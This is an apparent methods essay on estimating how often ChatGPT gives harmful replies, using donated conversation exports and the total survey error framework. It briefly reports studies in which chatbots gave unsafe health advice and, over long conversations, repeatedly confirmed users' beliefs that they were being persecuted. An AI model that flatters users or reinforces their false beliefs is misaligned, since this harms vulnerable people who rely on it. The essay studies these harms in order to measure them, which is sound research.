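# Estimating chatbot harms from donated conversation exports: how far the total survey error framework applies

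## Survey error and donated chat exports: the basic ideas

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps a history of each user's messages and its replies. Users can ask the provider for a copy of that history, called an export. Some users give their exports to researchers, which social scientists call data donation. Researchers can try to estimate from enough donated exports how often the chatbot produces harmful outputs, meaning messages rated under a stated rubric as likely to cause harm, whether or not harm followed.

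Donated exports are one of the few ways outsiders can read people's conversations with chatbots. Providers hold complete logs, but their published studies mostly describe usage in aggregate, and outsiders cannot check the conversations behind the figures. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained exports of 138,000 ChatGPT conversations from 300 people, spanning December 2022 to January 2026.

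Still, 300 volunteers are only part of the user base, and software may mislabel a message. Survey researchers have dealt with such problems for decades. Their standard tool is total survey error, a framework that traces the gap between an estimate and the truth to each step of data collection. They developed it for learning about people through interviews and questionnaires, and how much of it applies to a chatbot's output is an open question.

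### The export and the right behind it

*GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental impact of chatbot use, instructs participants to export their conversations by opening ChatGPT's settings, selecting "Data Controls" and clicking "Export Data". After a wait, they receive an email with a link to a zipped folder, which contains the conversations in a file named conversations.json.

Large platforms offer such downloads mainly to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020, *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation*). The regulation has applied since May 2018. Article 15, the *Right of access by the data subject* (2016), entitles people to learn whether a company is processing personal data about them and to access those data. The company must supply a copy, in a commonly used electronic form if the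 request was made electronically. Article 20, the *Right to data portability*, lets people receive their data in a machine-readable format and pass them to someone else without hindrance. This right is narrower because it applies only where the processing is automated and rests on the person's consent or on a contract with them (Irish Data Protection Commission, *The right to data portability (Article 20 of the GDPR)*).

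The two articles also differ in how far they cover the chatbot's replies. Article 20 covers data that the person "has provided" to the company, which easily includes a user's prompts but, at least on a plain reading, not the chatbot's replies. Article 15 covers personal data concerning the user, whoever wrote them. That presumably includes a reply about the user's depression but might not include one about the French Revolution. The ChatGPT export contains both prompts and replies, so the difference has no practical effect for now. But studies of harmful outputs depend on the replies, to which users have a weaker legal claim than to their prompts.

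Article 12(5) lets companies refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", though the Data Protection Commission, in *Access and Portability*, calls this a high threshold and expects very few justified refusals. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that companies must grant access whatever the user's reason for asking, but René Mahieu, in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), warns that this could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that a request should also count as excessive where the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than data protection. Mahieu finds the wording ambiguous. It may cover only abusive requests, which companies can already refuse, or it may cover every request made for another purpose, including donating data to science.

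The proposal is not law. It is part of a larger package, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on that package on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, puts that in February. A weaker right would also not necessarily remove the export button. When Boeschoten and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one large company, WeChat, that restricted its download tool to the EU, and half of the people who gave Karnam and colleagues their ChatGPT exports lived in the United States.

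### Five steps from user to dataset

Boeschoten and colleagues describe a donation study in five steps. The researchers recruit participants, using ordinary survey sampling methods, and decide which exports they need. Each participant requests the export and stores it on their own device. Software on that device then extracts the variables the study needs. The participant reviews the result and decides whether to consent to sharing it. The researchers receive nothing until the participant has consented.

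The third step protects privacy, and Boeschoten and colleagues expect it to make people more willing to share. *GPTFootprint* came close to this model. Participants ran a short script in Google Colab, an online notebook, to count their queries, and they reported only the count. The researchers didn't see the chats, but the processing wasn't strictly local because Colab normally runs on Google's computers. Karnam and colleagues skipped the step. They paid donors $5 to upload whole conversations to a website, left out the file with names and phone numbers, and labelled the text afterwards with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

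Choosing between local processing and full transcripts is difficult in research on harm. Software on a donor's laptop can easily count queries, but deciding whether a reply about medication was dangerous takes judgement. If only the verdict leaves the device, researchers can never check it against the text. Boeschoten and colleagues acknowledge that, with local processing, others may be able to reproduce an analysis only from the extracted variables. Collecting full transcripts solves that problem but means asking people for the conversations they would most like to keep private.

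### Total survey error

Total survey error has no single standard version. A widely used one, from a 2009 textbook by Robert Groves and colleagues, divides errors into errors of representation, which concern who ends up in the data, and errors of measurement, which concern what the researchers record about them. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarises and builds on this version.

A telephone survey might ask adults in one country whether they have used a chatbot for medical advice in the past month. On the representation side, coverage error arises before anyone draws a sample, because the list of phone numbers omits some adults and includes business lines that belong to no particular adult. Sampling error arises because the researchers call only 1,000 of the numbers. Some of this error is chance, since calling a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different answer,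 but it can also be systematic if the procedure gives some people on the list a lower chance of selection. Nonresponse error arises when the people who refuse differ from the people who answer. Researchers often try to correct such imbalances by giving extra weight to under-represented groups, and adjustment error arises when this reweighting goes wrong.

The first measurement concern is validity, meaning whether the question captures the concept at all. For example, one respondent may count a calorie table as medical advice while another does not. The second is the gap between the true answer and the answer a person gives, which arises because people forget or feel embarrassed. Groves and colleagues call this gap measurement error, which is confusingly also the name for the whole family of errors; Sen and colleagues rename it response error. The last concern is processing error, such as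 when a coder files a free-text answer under the wrong heading.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Any of these errors can be systematic or random, and more data helps only with the random kind. Let *p* be the true rate and *p̂* the estimate from one study, and imagine repeating the study many times with the same procedure. The bias is the difference between the average of all those estimates and the truth, E[*p̂*] − *p*. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average: E[(*p̂* − E[*p̂*])²]. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, and it combines the two:

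MSE = E[(*p̂* − *p*)²] = bias² + variance

This is because the error *p̂* − *p* is the sum of (*p̂* − E[*p̂*]) and (E[*p̂*] − *p*). When we square this sum and average it, the cross term is zero, which leaves the variance plus the squared bias. The square root of the result gives the typical size of the error in the same units as the rate.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users receive at least one harmful output in some month. One team obtains the logs of 500 users drawn at random, with no refusals. Another collects 50,000 exports from volunteers, but users who received a harmful output are half as likely to donate as other users. The expected share of volunteers who received a harmful output is then 0.02 × 0.5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98), or about 1.01%.

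| | Random sample | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 50,000 |
| Average estimate | 2.00% | 1.01% |
| Bias | 0 | −0.99 points |
| Standard deviation (root of the variance) | 0.63 points | 0.04 points |
| Root mean squared error | 0.63 points | 0.99 points |

The second team has a hundred times as much data, but its mean squared error is two and a half times as large. A random sample of about 200 users would have given it the same error. The first team's estimate is crude because it rests on ten affected users, give or take three, but a confidence interval around it will usually contain the true value. The second team would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.1%, which is narrow but far from the true value of 2%. The factor of one half is invented, and the real factor could be greater than one.

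### The scheme for donated exports

The classical scheme assumes that a researcher asks questions. A donated export contains no answers to such questions, so Boeschoten and colleagues rebuilt the scheme around the steps of a donation study. *Computational Communication Research* published the final version in October 2022 as *A framework for privacy preserving digital trace data collection through data donation*. The paper's running example is a hypothetical study that uses the faces in Dutch teenagers' Instagram exports to test whether their emotions differ between home and elsewhere. The same ten errors follow in the same order, applied to a chatbot.

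| Error | What goes wrong | A chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The indicator does not match the concept | Researchers want to count encouragement of eating disorders and count every reply that mentions calories |
| Measurement | The platform's record diverges from what it should capture | A family shares one account, so a teenager's conversations appear under a parent's age |
| Extraction | The script misses relevant parts of the export | The script reads text only and skips the photo of a rash that the chatbot was assessing |
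| Algorithmic | The software mislabels what it reads | A classifier flags a poisoning scene in a user's crime novel as dangerous instructions |
| Integration | Sources do not line up when researchers merge them | The export uses universal time and a mood diary uses local time, so late-night chats land on the wrong day |
| Coverage | Some of the target population cannot enter the sample | A study of all users recruits from one online panel |
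| Sampling | The people selected differ from the list they came from | By chance, the 1,000 panel members who get an invitation include few heavy users |
| Nonresponse | Invited people decline, and they differ from the rest | A user whom the chatbot encouraged to self-harm ignores the invitation |
| Compliance | Willing people do not get through the procedure | The download link arrives the next day and the user has forgotten about the study |
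| Consent | People withhold some or all of the result | A user reviews the file and removes every conversation about mental health |

Boeschoten and colleagues single out construct error because it comes first and can spoil everything after it. If a study counts the wrong thing, careful extraction can't fix that. They insist that algorithmic error, which gets far more attention in the literature, is one error among several. A team that reports 95% accuracy for its LLM judge, a language model that labels the messages, has measured only that one error. Even that figure depends on a set of "true" labels, which Boeschoten and colleagues consider an error-prone stand-in for the concept. If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct the count for them, but good estimates of those rates are hard to get, especially for a model that its makers trained on other data.

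In a classical survey, compliance and consent error would both count as nonresponse, because in each case an invited person did not provide the full data. Separating them is useful because they have different remedies. Reminders and clear instructions help people who lost track of the email, but not people who have opened the file and would rather not share it. Boeschoten and colleagues think consent error may be substantial and may depend on the topic under study, which seems right for harmful conversations.

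Their general advice is to attach a questionnaire, so that the researchers know something about the people who drop out. If the answers explain who drops out, the data are what statisticians call "missing at random" and weighting can compensate, but it cannot if dropping out still depends on something nobody recorded. A questionnaire therefore helps a harm study only to the extent that its questions are closely related to the harm.

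*Best practices for studies using digital data donation* (2025) later turned these error sources into a workflow for setting up a study. Boeschoten and colleagues see starting from a traditional random sample as an advantage of their approach, but in practice studies can recruit differently. Karnam and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. That was reasonable for studying how use evolves over years, but a rate for all users estimated from such a sample would leave out casual users. The estimate would also depend heavily on weights, and the scheme offers little help with them because it stops before the analysis and has no row for adjustment error.

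### What changes when nobody asks a question

Sen and colleagues restore adjustment error in their framework, TED-On, which covers online traces in general: posts, likes, searches and other records that people leave on platforms without a researcher asking for them. The framework keeps the two families of error but separates the traces from the users who left them. Decisions about traces mostly affect measurement, and decisions about users affect representation, but one decision can affect both. For example, a researcher might search the exports for the word "suicide" to find relevant conversations. The search misses relevant conversations that use other words, which is a measurement problem. If teenagers tend to use other words, the search also removes teenagers from the data, which is a representation problem that may go unnoticed.

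TED-On also adds what Sen and colleagues call platform affordances error. A platform's design and norms shape what people do on it. For example, a character limit changes how they write, and a list of suggested friends changes whom they befriend. A researcher studying the people themselves has to separate their behaviour from the platform's influence on it.

The most useful part of the paper for chat exports is Sen and colleagues' warning that users and traces "are not mappings of responses and respondents". Unlike a survey response, a trace does not answer a stimulus that the researcher chose. A respondent is one member of the target population, but an account may belong to several people, an organisation or a program. Some traces have no identifiable user. A thousand traces are also not a thousand independent observations if a few people left most of them.

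Donation removes part of the difficulty, since every export comes from an account whose holder agreed to take part, but the observations are still not independent. Donors in Karnam and colleagues' study had an average of 461 conversations each, with a standard deviation of 531. Every donor had to have at least 100, so the spread must come from a minority with very long histories. An average over conversations therefore reflects that minority more than the typical donor.

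### Measuring a machine through its users

Survey researchers and social scientists built all these schemes to learn about people. In the Instagram example, the researcher uses the photo as evidence of the teenager's mood. A study of harmful outputs examines the chatbot's reply itself, which is recorded in the log. Because nobody has to remember the reply or admit to it, much of what Sen and colleagues mean by response error does not arise.

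Users still matter, because a chatbot replies only when someone writes to it. The mix of people who donate determines the mix of prompts, which in turn affects the rate of harm. Chatbots also influence users. Karnam and colleagues found that donors followed a direction the model had proposed in 18.3% of turns (a turn is one prompt with its reply). The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%. In TED-On, this kind of steering would count as platform affordances error and should be separated out, but in a study of chatbot harm it could be the main finding.

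In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) use total survey error to trace the uncertainty of a model's predictions back to the data behind them. The models they discuss predict facts about the world, such as whether a patient has sepsis, and the error is the distance between the prediction and the fact. A chatbot's reply is not a prediction that someone can later compare with the outcome. The same prompt can also produce a harmless reply on one occasion and a harmful one on the next, and the provider may replace the model during the study. It is therefore unclear whether the "true value" is the rate of harmful replies among those that users happened to receive or the model's tendency to produce them. Survey researchers seldom face that choice when they ask people their age. Each category of survey error therefore needs a fresh test of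 whether it still describes a real gap between estimate and truth when researchers sample people in order to measure what a machine wrote to them.

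## Defining the harm rate to be estimated

The first task is to decide exactly which rate to estimate. The question "How often does ChatGPT give dangerous health advice?" does not specify what counts as dangerous or whether to count messages, conversations or people. It also does not specify which users, model versions and dates to include. In the study this section works through, the choice of denominator alone changes the rate from under 2% to 57%.

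*What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article for social scientists, asks researchers to define the quantity they want to estimate precisely and without reference to any statistical model. For a chatbot, that quantity could be the share of health conversations that adults in Brazil had with GPT-5.1 on ChatGPT in November 2025 in which at least one reply was unsafe under a stated rubric. If a study leaves out any part of this definition, that part will depend on which files people happen to donate. For example, a study that names no dates will cover whatever dates are in its donors' histories.

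### Harmful outputs and realised harm

Suppose a chatbot gives a pregnant woman specific doses of a medicine and doesn't suggest asking a doctor. The reply is a harmful output, and a rater can judge it because it is in her export. The export doesn't show whether she took the medicine, or whether it injured her or the baby, unless she later told the chatbot. An injury would be realised harm, which logs contain very little about.

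Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure both. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, employs two of the four authors. They call a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions "disempowerment potential". Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. They then searched for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret at following the chatbot's advice. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%.

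Sharma and colleagues regard the second set of figures as a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets a decision may never return to the chat to say so. That is plausible, but it assumes that the software rarely flags regret where there is none. At a rate of about 2 conversations in 10,000, a few false alarms could outnumber the cases it misses.

Estimating whether the chatbot *caused* harm requires still more information. Let *Y*₁ be 1 if a user comes to harm after reading the chatbot's reply and 0 if not, and let *Y*₀ be 1 if the same user would have come to harm without that reply and 0 if not. The effect on that user is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, and an export usually shows neither value. Researchers who followed up their donors could learn *Y*₁, but they would still need a comparison group to estimate the average of *Y*₀. They would also have to specify the alternative to the reply: a web search,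 a visit to a doctor, no advice at all, or a better reply from the same chatbot.

A randomised trial shows how much the comparison matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK fictional medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

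In the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, but the people using them named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Much of this damage arose between the chatbot's reply and the user's decision, so someone who had only the transcripts would have missed it. It is also possible to overestimate harm. Most people who used a model chose the wrong course of action, but so did most of the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial can't be used to estimate how much harm today's chatbots do, because the scenarios were invented and the models are now old, but it shows that the quality of the replies is a poor guide to their effect on users, in either direction.

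Most studies of donated exports should therefore estimate the rate of harmful outputs, and call it that. This rate is still useful, because a regulator can learn from it how often a product gives dangerous advice without waiting until someone can prove an injury.

### The four-country health study

The most detailed attempt so far is *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella published in October 2026. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan between December 2025 and February 2026 through Clickworker, a platform for paid online tasks. The donors uploaded their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations, and stated their age and gender. Two thirds of the donors were men.

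The researchers grouped the conversations by topic and had a language model sort the likely health conversations by purpose, such as questions about symptoms or fitness coaching. This left 15,555 health conversations from 754 of the donors. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the LLM judge. For each reply, the judge received up to five preceding turns and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the reply was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how adequate the reply's safeguards were, such as a warning or advice to see a doctor. It then combined these ratings into an overall safety score, where 7 means exceptionally safe, 4 moderately safe, 3 somewhat unsafe and 1 highly dangerous.

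The scale and scoring rules come from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose to give each conversation the score of its lowest-scoring reply, and to call a conversation high-risk if its score was 3 or below. By this measure, 20.6% of health conversations in Nigeria were high-risk, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan.

The cut at 3 is reasonable, since 3 is the first label with "unsafe" in it, but the result depends on it. Only 4.4% to 6.0% of conversations, depending on the country, scored 1, and another 9.8% to 13.6% scored 2. A cut at 2 would therefore have put the high-risk share somewhere between 14% and 20%, and a cut at 1 would have put it at around 5%. Both figures would be correct, but they use different definitions of harm.

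Under the scoring rules, the judge should give a score of 2 or 3 if harm is likely *or* if the possible harm is very severe, though good safeguards can add a point. Taken literally, this means a reply about chest pain can count as high-risk because a heart attack is possible, even if the reply is unlikely to mislead anyone. This may partly explain why 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms and existing conditions were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. Some of that gap reflects what people asked rather than how well ChatGPT answered.

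Researchers must also choose what counts as a health conversation. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the same donated data after removing users with very short histories. They found personal health information in 21.3% of conversations, whereas Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed 7.7% as health conversations. A conversation in which someone mentions their diabetes while planning a holiday would count towards the first figure but probably not the second, although a bad reply there may be just as dangerous as one in a health conversation.

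### Messages, conversations and users

The unit makes an even larger difference. Of the donors who had at least one health conversation, 51.6% in Nigeria, 58.3% in India, 58.5% in Brazil and 61.7% in Pakistan had at least one that was high-risk. Pooling the country figures gives four different answers from one set of scores:

| Share of | High-risk |
|---|---|
| all 202,590 donated conversations | 1.7% |
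| the 15,555 health conversations | 22% |
| all 1,252 donors | 35% |
| the 754 donors with a health conversation | 57% |

The first figure treats every conversation outside the health group as harmless, although nobody scored them. Otherwise, all four figures are sound. The second is relevant to someone about to ask a health question, and the fourth to someone who wants to know how many people the problem affects. Readers go wrong when they mistake one figure for another, for instance by taking "57% of users" to mean that more than half of all health advice is unsafe.

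The share of users with at least one high-risk conversation depends heavily on how much they use the chatbot. If every health conversation had a 22% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, a user with five such conversations, the median in this study, would have a 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%, chance of at least one high-risk conversation. The share also grows with time, because a donor who joined in December 2022 had three years in which to receive one bad reply, while a donor who joined last autumn had a few months. This share is therefore hard to interpret without a fixed period, such as a month of use.

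The lowest-score rule creates a similar problem inside each conversation. Adding a reply can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of scoring 3 or below, again independently. Then the chance that a conversation counts as high-risk is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, where *k* is the number of scored replies:

| Scored replies | Chance that the conversation is high-risk |
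|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |

The chatbot is equally safe in all three rows. In real conversations the replies are not independent, because one dangerous topic tends to produce several bad replies, so the increase would usually be slower, though it would still occur. The judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report no adjustment for length, so part of any difference they find between two groups of conversations could be due to people talking for longer in one of them.

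The rule is still defensible, because one wrong dosage can be enough to hurt someone even when the other nine replies are sensible. The simplest remedy is to report the rate per reply as well, or to compare conversations of similar length.

A rate per reply, however, can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 30 to 50 exchanges or more in which the chatbot repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In most of the patterns they examined, the potential for distorted beliefs grew as the conversation went on. A single "you're absolutely right" might look harmless, because the harm comes from repetition. The reply is a natural unit for counting dosage errors, but this kind of harm has to be counted per conversation, or perhaps over the user's whole history.

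### Scoring with and without the user's history

So far the judge has had no information about the user beyond the last few turns. Kempermann and colleagues provide the best argument against scoring that way. They had health and finance professionals invent client profiles with low, medium and high vulnerability, and collected answers to general advice questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge scored each answer twice, once for a generic user (context-blind) and once for a user with a given profile (context-aware). The average context-aware score was 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, down from a context-blind score of 5 ("safe"), while for users with low vulnerability the average stayed the same or rose slightly.

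Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve this by mentioning their circumstances, adding up to five personal facts to the prompt. The answers for highly vulnerable users improved to almost 4, but the blind and aware scores still differed by about one point. They did not check their judge against human experts, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the size. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) reports similar evidence from a benchmark that pairs user profiles with requests that could be dangerous for that user in particular. Models met the user-specific safety standard only 18.6% of the time on average.

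Both studies used invented people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could repeat the exercise with real users because exports contain each user's earlier conversations. For every health conversation, they had a model list the lasting, health-related facts that the user had already revealed, such as chronic illnesses, habits, family situation or money problems. The judge then scored the replies again using this profile.

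The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. About one in four conversations that had looked safe became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became safe. One conversation, in which ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises for muscle tone, fell from a score of 6 to 1 when the judge learned that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. Another, in which ChatGPT encouraged a user to become closer to a relative, fell from 7 to 1 when the profile showed that this relative had abused the user as a child. Fitness coaching, which had looked like one of the safer topics, became one of the riskiest.

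These figures cover only the 5,657 health conversations, from 427 users, that came after the user had revealed something relevant, because the researchers could rescore only those. Even without the profile, 29.3% of them were high-risk, compared with 22% of all health conversations. In Nigeria the shares were 38.3% and 20.6%. This is unsurprising, since people with more illnesses have more to disclose. With the profile, the share was 44.9%, but it would be a mistake to report that as the true rate for all health conversations. Using the new scores where they exist and the old ones everywhere else gives an overall rate of about 28%.

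Either the profile or the new instructions could have caused the change. The second prompt tells the judge to look for vulnerabilities and allows it to take off a point for users who have many. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the rubrics for likelihood, severity and safeguards were identical in both rounds, and that all three scores moved towards greater risk. This is reassuring, but searching a profile for weaknesses might lead the judge to rate everything as riskier. A stronger test would give the judge a different user's profile. If the scores fell by nearly as much, the profile's content would explain little of the change. The examples of surgery and abuse suggest that the content often does explain it.

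### Is there a single true value?

In survey methodology, measurement error is a "departure from the true value" for a sampled unit, a definition Sen and colleagues adopt from Groves. The definition assumes that each unit has one true value.

That value is unclear for the reply about heavy exercises. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the difference between the two rounds as risk that context-blind scoring *misses*, which implies that the context-aware score is the true one. But the context-blind score is a sensible measure of something else, namely how safe the reply is for people in general who might ask the same thing. If advice is fine for 95 out of 100 people and dangerous for the other five, a judge who calls it safe for a generic user has made no mistake.

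The profile may also be incomplete or out of date, because it contains only what the user happened to tell ChatGPT. A doctor with the patient's file might disagree with both scores, and an undiscovered allergy would change the risk again. There seem to be at least three candidates for the true value, depending on whether we judge the reply by the conversation alone, by everything the user had told ChatGPT, or by all the facts about the user.

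*Measured or Real?* (2026), which deals with measurements produced by AI models, gives a more flexible definition. It defines a unit's target value as its average over repeated measurements, where the researcher specifies what varies between them. For the exercise advice, we could average over everyone who might send that prompt, or hold the user fixed and average only over repeated runs of the judge. Both values are well defined, but the researcher has to choose between them, because careful measurement can't determine which one to use.

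The best choice depends on the purpose. The second candidate is probably best for judging the provider, since it measures whether ChatGPT failed to use information it had. ChatGPT has a fact from an earlier chat only if the product can carry it over, and users can turn its memory off. Zaman and Hoque found records of ChatGPT's memory updates in the donated files, so a researcher could build the profile from what ChatGPT had saved instead of from everything the user wrote. The third candidate is closest to realised harm, but an export alone will rarely be enough to estimate it.

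### Which ChatGPT?

The last part of the definition is the model. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a companion paper on the same donors, give the period covered as December 2022 to February 2026. During those three years OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times. Because the export records which model answered, they could separate the versions. Among the 14,420 health conversations that involved only one major model, the high-risk shares were:

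| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 came in between and were almost indistinguishable. The smaller "mini" versions did worse than the full models, with GPT-5-mini at 30% to 41%. The figures for GPT-5.2 are the least reliable because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

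The rise in the high-risk share until GPT-5.2 doesn't establish that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because people may have brought more serious problems to the newer models as they came to trust them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for the type of question and the country, and the order of the models stayed the same. They also looked at 240 users who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, and the high-risk share within that group rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. This makes it less likely that a change of users explains the increase, but a person's health and questions can also change between one model and the next. They suggest that newer models may also sustain longer conversations, which under the lowest-score rule would raise the rate even if each reply were as safe as before. They conclude only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

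The differences between versions also affect the headline figure. An overall rate is a weighted average,

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *r* is the rate for one version and each *w* is that version's share of the conversations. Brazil's 22.3% is such an average. It is far too high for GPT-3.5 and far too low for GPT-5.1, and it would have been different if the donors had started using ChatGPT a year later. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. The Indian exports run to February 2026 and the others only to December 2025, so the mix of versions is not the same.

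By the time the study came out, none of its main model versions was still in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3.5 long before. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 13 February. GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and GPT-5.2 on 12 June, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. On 7 October OpenAI began to introduce GPT-6 for ordinary chats. This turnover was predictable, because OpenAI says it will generally keep a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing a successor, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella needed about that long just to collect the exports.

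A chatbot can change while its version number stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In June it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, its most-used model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. When OpenAI retires a model, old conversations continue on a newer one, so a single conversation can contain replies from two models. A careful definition of the harm rate should therefore specify the dates as well as the version.

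A study of the *current* ChatGPT could send the prompts from donated exports to the new model. This would hold the questions constant, and collecting several replies to each prompt would also measure the model's tendency to produce harmful ones. OpenAI still offered the retired models to developers when it removed them from ChatGPT, so researchers could compare old and new versions in this way. However, users react to what they read, so the rest of the donated conversation no longer fits after the first new reply. The test may also lack the system prompt and memory that the user had. A rate from past exports and a rate from replayed prompts are therefore different target quantities. The first is better for estimating what a provider exposed its users to, and the second for judging whether the product is safe now.

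All of this counts as construct error in the total survey error framework, and that category **carries over with changes**. A study that counts unsafe replies but reports them as injuries makes an ordinary construct error. The category needs changing because a clear concept is usually enough to establish the true value in a survey, but for a chatbot's reply the researchers must also specify whose risk they mean and what the judge may know about that person.

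## Which users and conversations can be reached at all

After choosing a target population, researchers have to compare it with the people and accounts they could recruit. Coverage error occurs when some members of the population have no chance of entering the sample, or when the sample includes units that don't belong to the population.

Let *u* be the share of the population that a study cannot reach, *p*_C the harm rate among people it can reach, and *p*_U the rate among everyone else. The true rate is

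*p* = (1 − *u*)*p*_C + *u p*_U

Even if everything else goes well, the study will estimate *p*_C, so its bias is

*p*_C − *p* = *u*(*p*_C − *p*_U)

The bias is therefore small if the study misses few people, or if the people it misses have a similar harm rate to the rest. Researchers can sometimes estimate *u*, but they seldom know *p*_U because they have not read the missed people's conversations.

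### Who cannot donate

Both large donation studies described so far recruited on websites for paid online tasks, so people who hadn't registered there could not take part. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that many of their donors are students and that fewer hold salaried office jobs than in the general adult population. They limit their conclusions to active, digitally literate ChatGPT users reachable through Clickworker. Some donation studies draw on a much narrower group. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates.

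Children are missing too, as the youngest age bracket in both crowdwork studies starts at 18. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's large 2025 study of its own logs also excluded under-18s, as well as logged-out users and business accounts.

Whether someone can donate also depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, people who use ChatGPT without logging in cannot export from its settings, and neither can members of Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspaces. OpenAI refers those members to the workspace's owner, usually their employer. In university workspaces, export is off until an administrator enables it (OpenAI, *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*).

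Workplace use is growing fast. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that ChatGPT Enterprise's text output rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Companies also build their own chatbots on OpenAI's models through its developer interface. If an insurer's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the customer's ChatGPT export will not include that conversation, even if an OpenAI model generated the reply.

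Other services may offer no usable export. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose ChatGPT because its export gives users a complete history with dates and times. Their data therefore leave out people who mainly use Google's Gemini or the assistants in WhatsApp or search engines. Estimates from ChatGPT exports apply only to ChatGPT and don't support claims about "AI chatbots" in general.

Some of the people whom a chatbot harmed most may be dead or too ill to take part. To request an export for them, relatives would need access to the email inbox or phone number linked to the account, which they may not have. The GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data, although member states may make their own rules (recital 27). These users are too few to change the overall rate of harmful outputs much, but they could make up a large share of the most serious cases.

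Researchers can look for serious cases directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collected logs from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some logs came through a non-profit organisation, and journalists referred some of the participants. After logs without signs of delusion were excluded, 19 usable logs remained. These logs can show how such conversations develop, but they can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, because the cases were selected for the harm and the size of the user population they came from is unknown.

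### Why weighting cannot restore a missing group

Weighting can correct an imbalance only between groups that are in the sample. For example, 77% of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian donors were men. If half of India's ChatGPT users are women, the researchers could count each woman about 2.2 times and each man about 0.65 times. This would help if the women who donated resemble the women who didn't.

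If person *i* has a chance π*ᵢ* of entering the sample, the standard weight is 1/π*ᵢ*, so someone with a chance of 1 in 1,000 stands for 1,000 people. If everyone in a group has a chance of zero, their weight is undefined, and the sample contains no one from the group to weight. Sampling more people from other groups doesn't solve this problem.

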